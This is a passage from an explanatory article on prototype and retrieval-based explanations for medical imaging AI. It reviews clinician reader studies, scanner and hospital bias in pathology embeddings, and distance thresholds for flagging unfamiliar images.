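### Estimating a fetus's age from an ultrasound image

Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from the same 65 images three times, at least a day apart. The first time, they saw only the image. The second time, they also saw the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks. The third time, they saw the image, the estimate and four prototypes, with the matching regions highlighted. The researchers explained the display with the phrase "this looks like that" but deliberately didn't tell the clinicians how to use it.

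| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers inside the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | n/a | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | n/a | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Time per image | Not comparable | 17.2 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

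The model's estimate reduced the clinicians' error by a third. The prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The test behind that p-value treats the second and third stages as if different people had taken part. The study also lists how much the error changed for each of the ten clinicians, and these changes give a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The prototypes could have been fairly helpful or slightly harmful.

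The model's average error on these images was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. In the third stage, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance. The primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment had made the same kind of mistake.

Nicolson and colleagues expected explanations to increase trust, trust to increase reliance, and reliance to improve accuracy, but the prototypes had no significant effect on any of the three. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0, and with "I distrust the algorithm" from 2.5 to 3.1. The clinicians' confidence in their own answers rose significantly, but only by 0.06 points, and they were seeing the images for the third time. They also ended the study less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning to estimate fetal age in their own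 practice (3.5, down from 4.3 at the start).

### Why some clinicians improved and others got worse

With the prototypes, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate and four less accurate. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse.

| Participant | Answers inside the model's range, before and after adding prototypes | Change in error | Participant's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
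| 0 | 49%, then 98% | −7.1 days | Seeing the area the model used improved trust and understanding |
| 1 | 29%, then 37% | −7.1 days | The display suggested where to look but was sometimes "completely off" |
| 4 | 100%, then 100% | −1.1 days | "Helped in estimation" |
| 8 | 97%, then 69% | +4.4 days | "They made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |

Participant 0 started following the model almost every time, while participant 8 stopped looking at its predictions. Because the model was more accurate than the clinicians, participant 0 made smaller errors and participant 8 made larger ones. Both seem to have used the prototypes to decide whether to trust the model in general, although case-based explanations are meant to help clinicians decide whether to trust it on a particular image. Participant 1 improved as much as participant 0 while still mostly disagreeing with the model,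 perhaps through practice or by moving partway towards its estimates.

Some of the matches confused the clinicians. One complained that the boxes were sometimes on the back of the skull and sometimes on the forehead, although the head in the test image was in a different position. Another couldn't understand why some of the explanations came from fetuses of a completely different age. This may be because Nicolson and colleagues let a prototype count towards several ages, since fetuses of similar ages look alike. A physician might be just as puzzled if the explanation for "melanoma" matched part of the patient's mole to a nevus.

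The display also didn't fit how sonographers work. They normally reason from measurements and anatomical landmarks, and none of the ten had used heatmaps to analyse images before. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that interpreting an unfamiliar display may have distracted them from the task, though the study didn't measure mental effort.

Four clinicians found the explanations helpful and six did not. Those who rated them more helpful tended to improve more. This could mean that clinicians can tell when an explanation is helping them, or it could be chance, because the researchers checked 47 possible predictors of improvement, including age, experience and questionnaire answers. Three were significant at the usual 5% threshold, and two or three would be expected by chance. Nothing known before the third stage predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use these results to decide which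 staff should see prototypes.

### An unfamiliar task in a fixed order

Sonographers usually estimate a fetus's age by comparing body measurements, such as head circumference, with a growth chart. No one is trained to do it by eye, so the clinicians had little expertise for checking the model's matches. A dermatologist would be much better placed to judge whether two moles look alike.

The clinicians also all went through the stages in the same order, so they had seen every image twice and the model's estimate once before they saw the prototypes. Their answers in the third stage could have improved with practice or worsened with boredom. If half the group had seen the prototypes in the second stage and the estimate alone in the third, the researchers could have separated these effects from the effect of the prototypes.

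The images also happened to be difficult for the model. Its average error was 7.7 days on the larger collection that Nicolson and colleagues chose them from. Clinicians might trust the model more, or have less reason to question its matches, on more typical images.

### A box on the X-ray or a typical case beside it

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a much larger experiment that used a simulated AI to compare marked regions directly with prototypes. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues showed eight chest X-ray cases to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine.

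The physicians read a short note about each patient and opened the X-ray. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, which was right in six of the eight cases, and could accept, change or reject it. One group saw a box around the supposed abnormality on the patient's X-ray. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with text explaining that the AI had found the two images similar. Radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the typical X-rays by hand.

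The overall figures in the table combine the reported results in the proportions of the test, with three-quarters of the advice right.

| | Box on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Time considering the advice, AI right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time considering the advice, AI wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

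When the AI was right, physicians were significantly more accurate with the box than with the typical X-ray. When the AI was wrong, the 2.5-point difference could easily have been due to chance. Physicians also decided significantly faster with the box. Even with the box, they were only about as accurate overall as the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

The press release opens with a warning that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area. The evidence is a measure the researchers call "simple trust", which is how quickly a physician's diagnosis comes to match the advice. Boxes increased simple trust whether the AI was right or wrong. However, a box makes advice quicker to check because the physician has only one place to look, whereas checking against a typical X-ray means comparing two whole images. The measure can't distinguish careless agreement from faster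 checking. Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong is a more direct test, and it doesn't show that boxes did more harm.

When the advice was right, the box helped physicians who weren't radiologists only if the AI's confidence score was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The scores were random, but the researchers matched the explanations to them, using tighter boxes and more typical X-rays when the score was high. The different results could therefore come from the score, the quality of the explanation or both.

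Every physician saw either boxes or typical X-rays, so the experiment can't show whether the boxes helped physicians or the typical X-rays hindered them. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared chest X-ray advice with and without marked regions. According to Nicolson and colleagues, the marks could help physicians who weren't radiologists, but radiologists didn't improve significantly. All the advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether marks make people accept incorrect advice.

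The 2024 experiment also doesn't show what would happen if a display combined the two explanations, because no physician saw both a box and a typical X-ray. Boxes on both images might make it faster to compare them, or they might only give the physician more to check.

A real AI may also highlight worse regions. The radiologists who drew the boxes knew which abnormality each one should show, whereas a network might highlight a rib or a chest drain.

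### Prototypes for lung nodules

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested prototypes from a real model, Proto-Caps, in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*. Proto-Caps rates lung nodules on CT scans from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant), based on features that radiologists use, such as how sharp the nodule's margin is and whether it has spikes. The model finds the closest prototype for each feature and calculates the malignancy rating from these prototypes.

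The explanation can include a score for each feature and a picture of an earlier nodule that illustrates the feature. The radiologist can see from the feature's name how the two nodules are supposed to be alike, which an unnamed box doesn't show. But the picture shows the whole nodule, so the radiologist still has to find the relevant part.

Six radiologists at University Hospital Ulm assessed 36 nodules. For 12, they saw only the model's malignancy rating. For another 12, they also saw the feature scores, and for the last 12, they saw the scores and the prototypes. The model was wrong on half the nodules in each set. An assessment counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference rating.

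When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate if they saw both the scores and the prototypes. They were least accurate with that display when the model was wrong, and in those cases the scores alone made little difference. They also tended to be more confident in the model's wrong answers as the explanation became more detailed. Lay participants shown nearest neighbours had responded similarly in the dog-breed experiment.

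Gallée and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that prototypes can persuade radiologists of a wrong answer, but the evidence is weak. Six radiologists and six wrongly rated nodules give only 36 readings for each display. Each display also used different nodules, so the results could partly reflect which set was harder. The radiologists worked from single slices instead of full 3D scans and had no patient history, which Gallée and colleagues suggest may have made them less confident and easier to influence.

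Three of the six radiologists said that the prototypes helped them judge malignancy, and five said the same of the feature scores. Four said that the prototypes made their work easier. Several saw the explanations as a second opinion that could confirm their assessment or prompt them to think again. Yet the radiologists were less likely to correct the model's errors when they had the full explanation.

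### Three readers try IAIA-BL

IAIA-BL, the mammography model that learned from a radiologist's markings, has had only a very small trial. *A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists*, by Mitra, Barnett and Rudin, describes a preliminary test with a radiologist, a physicist and a student at Duke University. The readers estimated how likely each breast mass was to be malignant, with and without a panel that showed the AI's predictions and had buttons to open the explanations.

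All three became more confident when the AI was right. The student's estimates improved whether the AI was right or wrong, the physicist's got worse when it was wrong, and the radiologist's didn't change. The test had only one reader of each kind, so it is very weak evidence about radiologists, physicists or students in general. The panel also added the predictions and explanations at the same time, so the test couldn't show which affected the readers.

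The trial was more useful for finding problems with the display. The two comparison cases at the top of the screen sometimes came from the same prototype, so the second added little new information. Mitra and colleagues fixed this by showing the nearest other prototype instead. This adds variety but may make the explanation less faithful, because the replacement case may have contributed less to the prediction.

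The highlighted regions can also be too large. According to *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), which presents a successor model, IAIA-BL's prototypes often highlighted more than the margin of the mass, and sometimes the entire lesion, so the user had to work out which part of the margin mattered. The new model learns prototypes of several sizes to mark finer details.

Radiologists also disagree about how to classify margins. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. IAIA-BL's margin labels scored 0.74 against the study physician's, while physicians in earlier studies scored 0.48 to 0.65 against each other. A radiologist who rejects one of the model's margin labels might therefore be reasonably disagreeing with the physician who supplied the reference labels. A larger reader study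 would need labels from several experts, or biopsy results for the malignancy predictions.

### A large gain in reading brain recordings

The most impressive result for prototypes comes from outside medical imaging. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that reads EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2024, but the figures here come from the 2022 preprint. The model sorts 50-second recordings into six categories, including seizures and several other potentially harmful patterns, by comparing each recording with 45 prototypes taken from earlier patients' recordings.

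Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them an EEG expert. They classified the same 100 recordings once with the AI and once without it, two weeks apart. Average accuracy was 47% without the AI and 71% with it, and all eight improved. Decisions took about 25 seconds without the AI and about 32 seconds with it.

Unlike the ultrasound study, this one varied whether people used the AI in the first or second session. The five who used it second gained 27 percentage points on average, and the three who used it first gained 20. Practice may explain some of that difference, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because the people who used the AI first also did better with it.

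However, the study didn't separate the effect of the prototypes from that of the predictions. With the AI, the screen showed a comparable recording beside a bar chart of the probabilities for all six categories, and without it, the screen showed neither. A person who ignored the comparable recording and chose the category with the tallest bar might have improved just as much. The participants' comments also suggest that the improvement may have come from the bar chart. One said it was useful to have the probabilities, and another said the AI seemed worst at finding comparable recordings.

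The ultrasound results show how misleading such a comparison can be. The average error fell from 23.5 to 14.3 days with the model's estimate and prototypes, but 7.8 of those 9.2 days came with the estimate alone. Nicolson and colleagues would have missed this if they had skipped the second stage. The EEG prototypes may have been more helpful than the ultrasound ones, since EEG readers learn to recognise patterns by eye, but testing this would have required a group that saw only the bar chart.

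The choice of recordings may also have made the AI look more useful than it would be in a hospital. Barnett and colleagues selected recordings on which experts largely agreed and represented all six categories equally. Recordings on which experts disagree are probably harder for the model too, and clinicians are more likely to want help with those.

### Retrieved cases with marked matches

Le and colleagues count the ultrasound experiment as the only clinician reader study in their survey's core list, but the survey excludes plain retrieval and signals such as EEGs. The core list includes the paper that introduced Proto-Caps, but not the separate study with six radiologists. One other core study tested explanations with two people, a medical student and a non-expert.

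The table compares the designs of these experiments with that of the Bayesian Teaching experiment by Folke and colleagues, which used examples selected for each patient.

| Experiment | Earlier images shown | Regions marked | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound, 10 clinicians | Prototypes from a fixed set | On both images | Prediction with and without prototypes |
| Chest X-rays, 220 physicians | One typical X-ray, for one group only | On the patient's X-ray, for the other group only | Marked region against typical X-ray |
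| Lung nodules, 6 radiologists | A prototype for each feature | None | Prediction with and without scores and prototypes |
| Mammograms, 3 readers | Prototypes | On the comparison cases | AI panel against no AI |
| EEG, 8 clinical staff | A comparable prototype recording | None | Prediction and prototype against no AI |
| Bayesian Teaching, 8 radiology trainees | Four X-rays selected for each patient | A heatmap on every X-ray | Heatmap with and without the four X-rays |

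No published experiment appears to have retrieved cases for each patient and shown clinicians which regions of the images matched. The Bayesian Teaching experiment came close, since its readers saw heatmaps on the patient's X-ray and on all four examples. But the heatmaps showed where the AI had found signs of a collapsed lung, not which regions matched across X-rays. The examples also didn't have to resemble the patient's X-ray.

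The ultrasound display marked matches on both images, but its prototypes came from a fixed set of 34. Experts could inspect all 34 before a hospital used the model, and clinicians who used it every day might learn which ones to ignore. Neither is practical when a search can return any of 100,000 images, so the results for fixed prototypes may not apply to retrieved cases, even if the boxes look the same.

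The missing study could follow the design of the bird experiment, with the boxes hidden from half of the physicians. It would have to be much larger than most of the studies above. Lay participants rejected about 35% of wrong bird labels without EMD-Corr's boxes and about 50% with them. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that large would require about 170 readings of wrong labels in each group. If the AI were wrong on one photograph in six, that would take 17 physicians per group, each assessing 60 photographs. The study would need somewhat more readings than this, because one physician's answers tend to resemble each other.

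## How new scanners, hospitals and patients change the retrieved cases

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from test images similar to those in the case library. A hospital that installs a retrieval system will use it on its own patients and equipment, so its images can differ from the library in several ways at once. The table separates these changes because each has a different effect on the search.

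| What changes | Example | Effect on distances | Effect on the neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image appearance | Another scanner, stain or scanning protocol | Images from the same equipment lie closer together, whatever the disease | Can shift towards the diagnosis that is common on that equipment |
| Patients' appearance | Children, or people with darker skin | Patients who look alike lie closer together, whatever the disease | Can shift towards the diagnosis that is common among similar-looking patients |
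| Disease frequency | A clinic with fewer melanomas than the library | None for any given image | Same count, but more of the "melanoma" labels are wrong |
| Disease absent from the library | A rare tumour | The nearest case may be far away or misleadingly close | Always wrong |

### A malignant slide with benign neighbours

Suppose the physician removes the mole and sends it to a pathology laboratory, which stains and scans a thin slice, then searches a library of earlier slides. A cancer centre supplied all the malignant slides in the library, scanned on scanner A, and a local clinic supplied benign slides, scanned on scanner B. The patient's slide is malignant but was scanned on scanner B.

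In a simplified example, the squared distance between two embeddings is the sum of a disease part and a scanner part. A different diagnosis adds 1 and a different scanner adds 4, in arbitrary units.

| Library cases | Disease part | Scanner part | Squared distance from the patient's slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, scanner A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Benign, scanner B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The nearest case is benign. If the clinic supplied at least 20 slides, all 20 nearest neighbours are benign and the vote returns "benign, 100%". The network represents the disease perfectly, since the disease part is 0 for every malignant case. The search fails only because the scanner part is larger than the disease part.

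The argument also holds for the cosine distance used in earlier examples if the software scales every embedding to a length of 1. The squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance, so both rank the cases in the same order.

This error arises when scanner and diagnosis are correlated in the library. That can easily happen when developers pool slides from several hospitals, because cancer centres see more cancer than other hospitals. An unfamiliar scanner alone isn't enough to cause the error. If every slide in the library came from scanner A, the patient's slide would be at a distance of 4 from the malignant cases and 5 from the benign ones, so the malignant cases would correctly rank first.

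The pathologist might find the wrong neighbours convincing because they have the same shade of pink as the patient's slide. If a separate classifier correctly labels the slide malignant and the display shows only cases with that label, those cases will all come from scanner A. Their different colours could then lead the pathologist to reject the label.

### Measuring whether neighbours share a disease or a hospital

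To find out how large the hospital's influence is in practice, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined the neighbours of 2,000 small image patches. The patches came from slides of five cancer types, each from a different organ, which five medical centres had supplied. For each patch, the researchers found the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance and calculated a robustness index:

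$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Both counts are totals over all 2,000 patches. If patches averaged 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index would be 0.75. A neighbour with the same cancer type and from the same centre adds to both totals, which pulls the index towards 1.

In this dataset, two patches picked at random share a cancer type about 21% of the time and a centre equally often. An embedding that captured neither would therefore score about 1. A score below 1 means the centre influences the neighbours more than the cancer type does.

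Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Phikon-v2 was meant to improve on Phikon but scored lower.

De Jong and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. With Phikon-v2, it identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. With Virchow2, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6%. Accuracy for cancer type may be lower partly because some patches don't contain enough tissue detail to reveal it. But the high accuracy for the centre leaves little doubt that the embeddings contain information that identifies the hospital.

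To look for the error in the scanner example, the researchers then took patches that a neighbour vote had labelled wrongly and checked which centres the neighbours with the wrong label came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, because all five centres had supplied both. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of those neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. Every model showed the effect to some degree.

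One model in the comparison, SRA, was designed to be less sensitive to such differences. The simple classifier identified the centre from SRA's embeddings only 69.2% of the time, and the cancer type only 48.6% of the time. SRA had trained on a small dataset of a single tissue, which may explain its poor results. A model can score low on hospital signatures simply because its embeddings contain less information of every kind.

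### PathoROB and the attempts to remove hospital signatures

Each cancer type in the 2025 test came from a different organ, so the test measured how well the embeddings separated organs as much as how well they separated diseases. PathoROB, a larger benchmark from some of the same researchers, also includes normal and cancerous tissue from the same organ. Kömen, de Jong, Hense and colleagues published the PathoROB study in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, it covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes, 34 medical centres and 20 foundation models.

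All 20 models had robustness problems. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from their embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. On slides used to test tumour detection, Phikon-v2's embeddings separated first by hospital, whereas Virchow2's separated first into normal and cancerous tissue and then by hospital. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate that patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

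Larger models trained on more varied data did best, as did models trained on images together with text reports. The ranking seems fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 models with a different measure and found similar rankings on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. Published tests could therefore help a hospital choose an embedding, even if none used its own slides.

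Correcting the embeddings afterwards substantially reduced hospital-driven errors in the PathoROB study but did not eliminate them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) takes the more expensive route of training ten existing models further. The difficulty with corrections follows from the geometry. If *u* is the difference between two embeddings due to disease and *v* the difference due to the scanner, the full squared distance is

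$$\|u + v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 + 2\,u \cdot v$$

The scanner example left out the last term, which is zero only when the scanner difference and the disease difference are perpendicular. If they are, software could delete the scanner's direction from every embedding without losing information about disease. De Jong and colleagues expect that the two directions usually overlap, partly because hospitals treat different patients, so deleting the scanner's direction would also remove some information about disease.

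### Why a trained classifier may cope better than a search

A classifier can still label cases correctly when its embedding carries a hospital signature. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours, varying the stain and the scanner under controlled conditions. Several foundation models, including Virchow and UNI-v2, were robust to these changes, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

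Training on varied stains might help a classifier more than it helps a neighbour search. The classifier can learn to give little weight to the parts of the embedding that change with the stain. A cosine search over the same embeddings has no weights to adjust, so the stain still affects the ranking. The classifier could then give the right label even if most of the supporting cases were retrieved because of their colour.

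The classifier's advantage has limits. In the 2025 study, an ordinary classifier was also more likely to misclassify the patches that a neighbour vote got wrong because of their centre. It made these errors even though its training data included patches from all five centres.

Comparisons between hospitals can't show whether the stain, the scanner or the patients caused a difference, because all three change together. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the stain by simulating measured changes in it while leaving the tissue the same. Developers could test retrieval the same way, by searching with one slide under two simulated stains and counting how many of the 20 nearest cases appear both times.

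The direct measurements of neighbours come mostly from pathology. For example, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) applies the robustness index to microscope slides of skin cancers, using 25 neighbours instead of 50. In radiology, the mammography models that learned characteristics of one manufacturer's machines suggest a similar problem, but those results concern predictions rather than retrieved cases.

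### When the patients change

A patient's appearance can affect distances much as a scanner can. If the library contains many dark-skinned patients with nevi but hardly any with melanoma, the nearest cases for a dark-skinned patient with melanoma may all be nevi. Age can have a similar effect. Growth plates, the soft bands in a child's bones, appear on an X-ray as dark lines, and their closest match in a library of adults may be a fracture.

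Skin tone is harder to treat as noise than a stain is, because some diseases look different on darker skin. Removing all information about skin tone from the embedding might also remove signs of disease. Mixing skin tones among the retrieved cases, as Xu and colleagues did, at least prevents all the matches from being based on skin tone alone.

When a disease becomes more or less common, a photograph's neighbours and their vote stay the same. Only the chance that the label is right changes, as with the earlier vote of 12 melanomas to 8 nevi. Suppose a neighbour vote labels 90% of melanomas correctly and mistakes 10% of nevi for melanomas.

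| Out of 1,000 moles | One in four is a melanoma, as in the library | One in 50 is a melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas labelled "melanoma" | 225 | 18 |
| Nevi labelled "melanoma" | 75 | 98 |
| "Melanoma" labels that are right | 75% | 16% |

A physician in the second clinic would need to doubt most "melanoma" labels, even though the software and the retrieved cases are no worse than before. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of change by testing whether a real dermatology model would generalise from telemedicine cases to photographs taken by patients and by clinicians. They adjusted for how common each skin condition was in each setting.

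### When the disease is missing from the library

If the library contains only melanomas and nevi, the vote can't give the right label for a basal cell carcinoma, another common skin cancer. If 17 of its 20 nearest neighbours are nevi, the screen will show "nevus, 85%" and pictures of five harmless moles, and the physician may send a patient with cancer home.

Prototype models have the same limitation. Le and colleagues note that a rare disease, an imaging artefact or a new scanner can produce an image that resembles none of the stored prototypes. The model then either matches the image to an unrelated prototype or gives low similarity scores to every diagnosis. Low scores could alert a reader who sees them, but softmax converts even low scores into percentages that add up to 100%.

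In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Rotemberg and colleagues point out that the studies in which AI beat expert dermatologists had not adequately tested it on diseases missing from the training data, or on images very different from the training images. Their 2019 competition was meant to test AI on both.

Retrieval has one advantage here, because a search can return cases of diseases that the classifier was not trained to identify, as in Tschandl's 2018 comparison. This works only if the library contains cases of the disease and the network's embedding happens to separate them from other diseases.

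### Altered photographs, 2022

Supporters of case-based classifiers sometimes argue that comparing a strange image with real examples should be safer than applying a learned rule. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on four sets of altered or unusual photographs, using a library that contained only ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Whole-image neighbours | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
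|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly artworks, such as cartoons | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| Photographs altered throughout to fool classifiers | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Photographs with an added "toaster" pattern | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |

The region-matching classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, beat ResNet-50 on every set, by 1.3 to 4.8 percentage points. They had been slightly worse than it on ordinary photographs.

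Region matching accounts for only part of the improvement. The plain neighbour vote gained 4.3 points on the photographs with the toaster pattern, and comparing patches added at most 0.6. On the artworks, however, the plain vote gained almost nothing, and comparing patches accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

The gains were also small compared with the drop in accuracy. ResNet-50 labels 76% of ordinary photographs correctly. The best case-based classifier mislabelled about three in four sketches and more than nine in ten of the photographs altered throughout. A reader would have seen up to five neatly matched images beside most of those wrong labels.

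Sketches and photographs with an added toaster pattern are poor substitutes for images from a new scanner. A sketch removes colour and most texture, but the outline it keeps is often enough to identify a goat. A new scanner also usually keeps the outline, but it changes the colour, contrast and fine texture that a pathologist may need to identify a cancer. The toaster pattern covers only part of the photograph, so a classifier can still match the patches around it, whereas a new scanner or stain affects every patch. The pattern was also designed to fool ResNet-50, which gave an advantage to any method that chooses the label differently.

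The test library contained only ordinary photographs, so an odd query differed from every class in roughly the same way. This resembles the harmless version of the scanner example, in which every library slide came from scanner A. The test did not cover the more dangerous version, in which the library includes images from the same source as the query, but most of them have a diagnosis that is wrong for the query.

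### Few case-based medical models face outside data

Hospitals need tests on medical images from a source that played no part in training. Le and colleagues found that only four of the 26 core studies with prototype explanations report such results:

| Study | Task |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Detecting breast cancer on mammograms |
| PANTHER | Cancer subtype and survival from microscope slides |
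| Lisazo and colleagues | Estimating age from brain MRI |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Estimating fetal age from ultrasound |

Only the first two involve disease. The evidence also looks thin for plain search systems, which the survey leaves out. For example, Roesel and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested their pathology search engines on slides from familiar sources.

None of these four studies is among the four that tested whether the explanations were faithful, so no study in the survey's core list has done both kinds of test. A model might rely on the ragged border of a mole in one hospital and on a ruler beside it in another, and neither kind of test alone would show the change. Innani and colleagues include both faithfulness and stability across scanners and stains among the criteria for a good explanation in pathology.

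Accuracy on outside data doesn't show whether the retrieved cases have changed. If a hospital's new scanner changed 15 of the 20 nearest cases but not their majority label, accuracy would stay the same even though most of the evidence shown to the reader had changed. An external test of a case-based model should therefore also measure how often the retrieved cases have the patient's diagnosis, and how many come from the same scanner or hospital.

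### Realistic skin cases in 2026

Networks have improved since the ResNet-50 experiments. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study that Anriot and colleagues published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026. The study used 1,117 cases, which deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of everyday practice. The AI models and 652 physicians sorted the lesions into nine categories.

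| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, a foundation model, using close-up images alone | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, also using ordinary photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than a year's experience of the technique | 59.1% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |

The better version of PanDerm beat the older network by 15.5 points and came within two points of the most experienced dermatologists, who were still significantly more accurate. The version that also received photographs and patient details did worse, so extra information about the patient doesn't always make a model more reliable.

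PanDerm did particularly well at separating benign from malignant lesions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82 and it correctly identified 94% of benign lesions, while the physicians scored 0.65 and 65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on benign and malignant lesions, so PanDerm must have caught about 70% of the malignant ones, fewer than expert dermatologists did. A physician who relied on PanDerm would therefore order few unnecessary biopsies but might miss about 30% of cancers.

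The study tested no case-based explanations, and its overall scores don't separate errors caused by rare diseases from those caused by poor images. But its 72.2% accuracy gives a realistic idea of how often a label may be wrong. At that rate, about 28 of every 100 patients get a wrong label, and a display that filters cases by the predicted label would show cases supporting the wrong label for all 28.

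The classifier's accuracy also affects whether marking the matching regions helps. At the acceptance and rejection rates from the bird experiment, CHM-Corr's boxes would raise the share of correct judgements only when the classifier was less than about 69% accurate. They would raise it with the older skin network and slightly lower it with the better version of PanDerm. Those rates come from lay people looking at birds, so the exact threshold won't apply to dermatologists. But a display that helps at one hospital could still do harm at another where the same classifier's accuracy is different.

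## Warning readers about unfamiliar images and updating the case library

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a case, even when nothing in the library is close to the new image. Software can detect this from the distances the search computes, then warn the physician or withhold the label.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed an early warning of this kind based on the neighbours' labels. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces an embedding. Their software finds the nearest training images at every layer, counts how many have a different label from the prediction, and compares this count with those for familiar images held back from training. If only 4% of the held-back images have at least as many neighbours with mismatched labels, the prediction's credibility is 4%. For distorted images and for classes missing from the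 training data, credibility was below 10%, while an ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%.

### Setting a threshold on distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ignored the labels and used distance alone. Their software scales every embedding to a length of 1 and measures the distance from the query *z* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the training set, *z*<sub>(*k*)</sub>:

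$$r_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

If *r<sub>k</sub>* is above a threshold, the software treats the image as unfamiliar. The developer usually sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images fall below it, which requires no unfamiliar images.

For the mole classifier, a developer could take 1,000 ordinary photographs that are not in the library, measure the distance from each to its 20th-nearest neighbour in the library, and sort the distances from smallest to largest. If the 950th distance is 0.62, the software would withhold its label for any new photograph with a distance above 0.62. The false-alarm rate would then be about 5% for photographs like those 1,000.

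The developer can't choose how many unfamiliar images the software will catch, because that depends on how they differ from the library. Sun and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object. With their better training method, 11% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar, on average, across five test collections, including textures and house numbers. When the unfamiliar images came from a similar collection of everyday objects, 39% passed.

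Suppose 20 of every 1,000 photographs at a clinic show a disease that the library lacks. The table applies those two rates.

| | 11% pass as familiar | 39% pass as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar photographs flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Familiar photographs flagged, out of 980 | 49 | 49 |
| Warnings that are correct | 27% | 20% |

Most warnings would be false alarms even with the better detection rate, and physicians might learn to ignore them. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar diseases.

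The choice of *k* also affects which images the software flags. With *k* = 1, a single odd photograph in the library could make a similar odd photograph look familiar. With *k* = 20, the software may flag a new image of a rare tumour because the library holds only five cases of it, even though those five are good cases to show.

A hospital can learn more from the rate of warnings than from any single warning. If it buys a new camera and the software flags 15 of the next 100 photographs instead of the expected five, an increase that large would happen by chance less than one time in 1,000. The hospital would then have reason to check the system, even if it couldn't tell which of the 15 labels were wrong.

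### Tests on medical images

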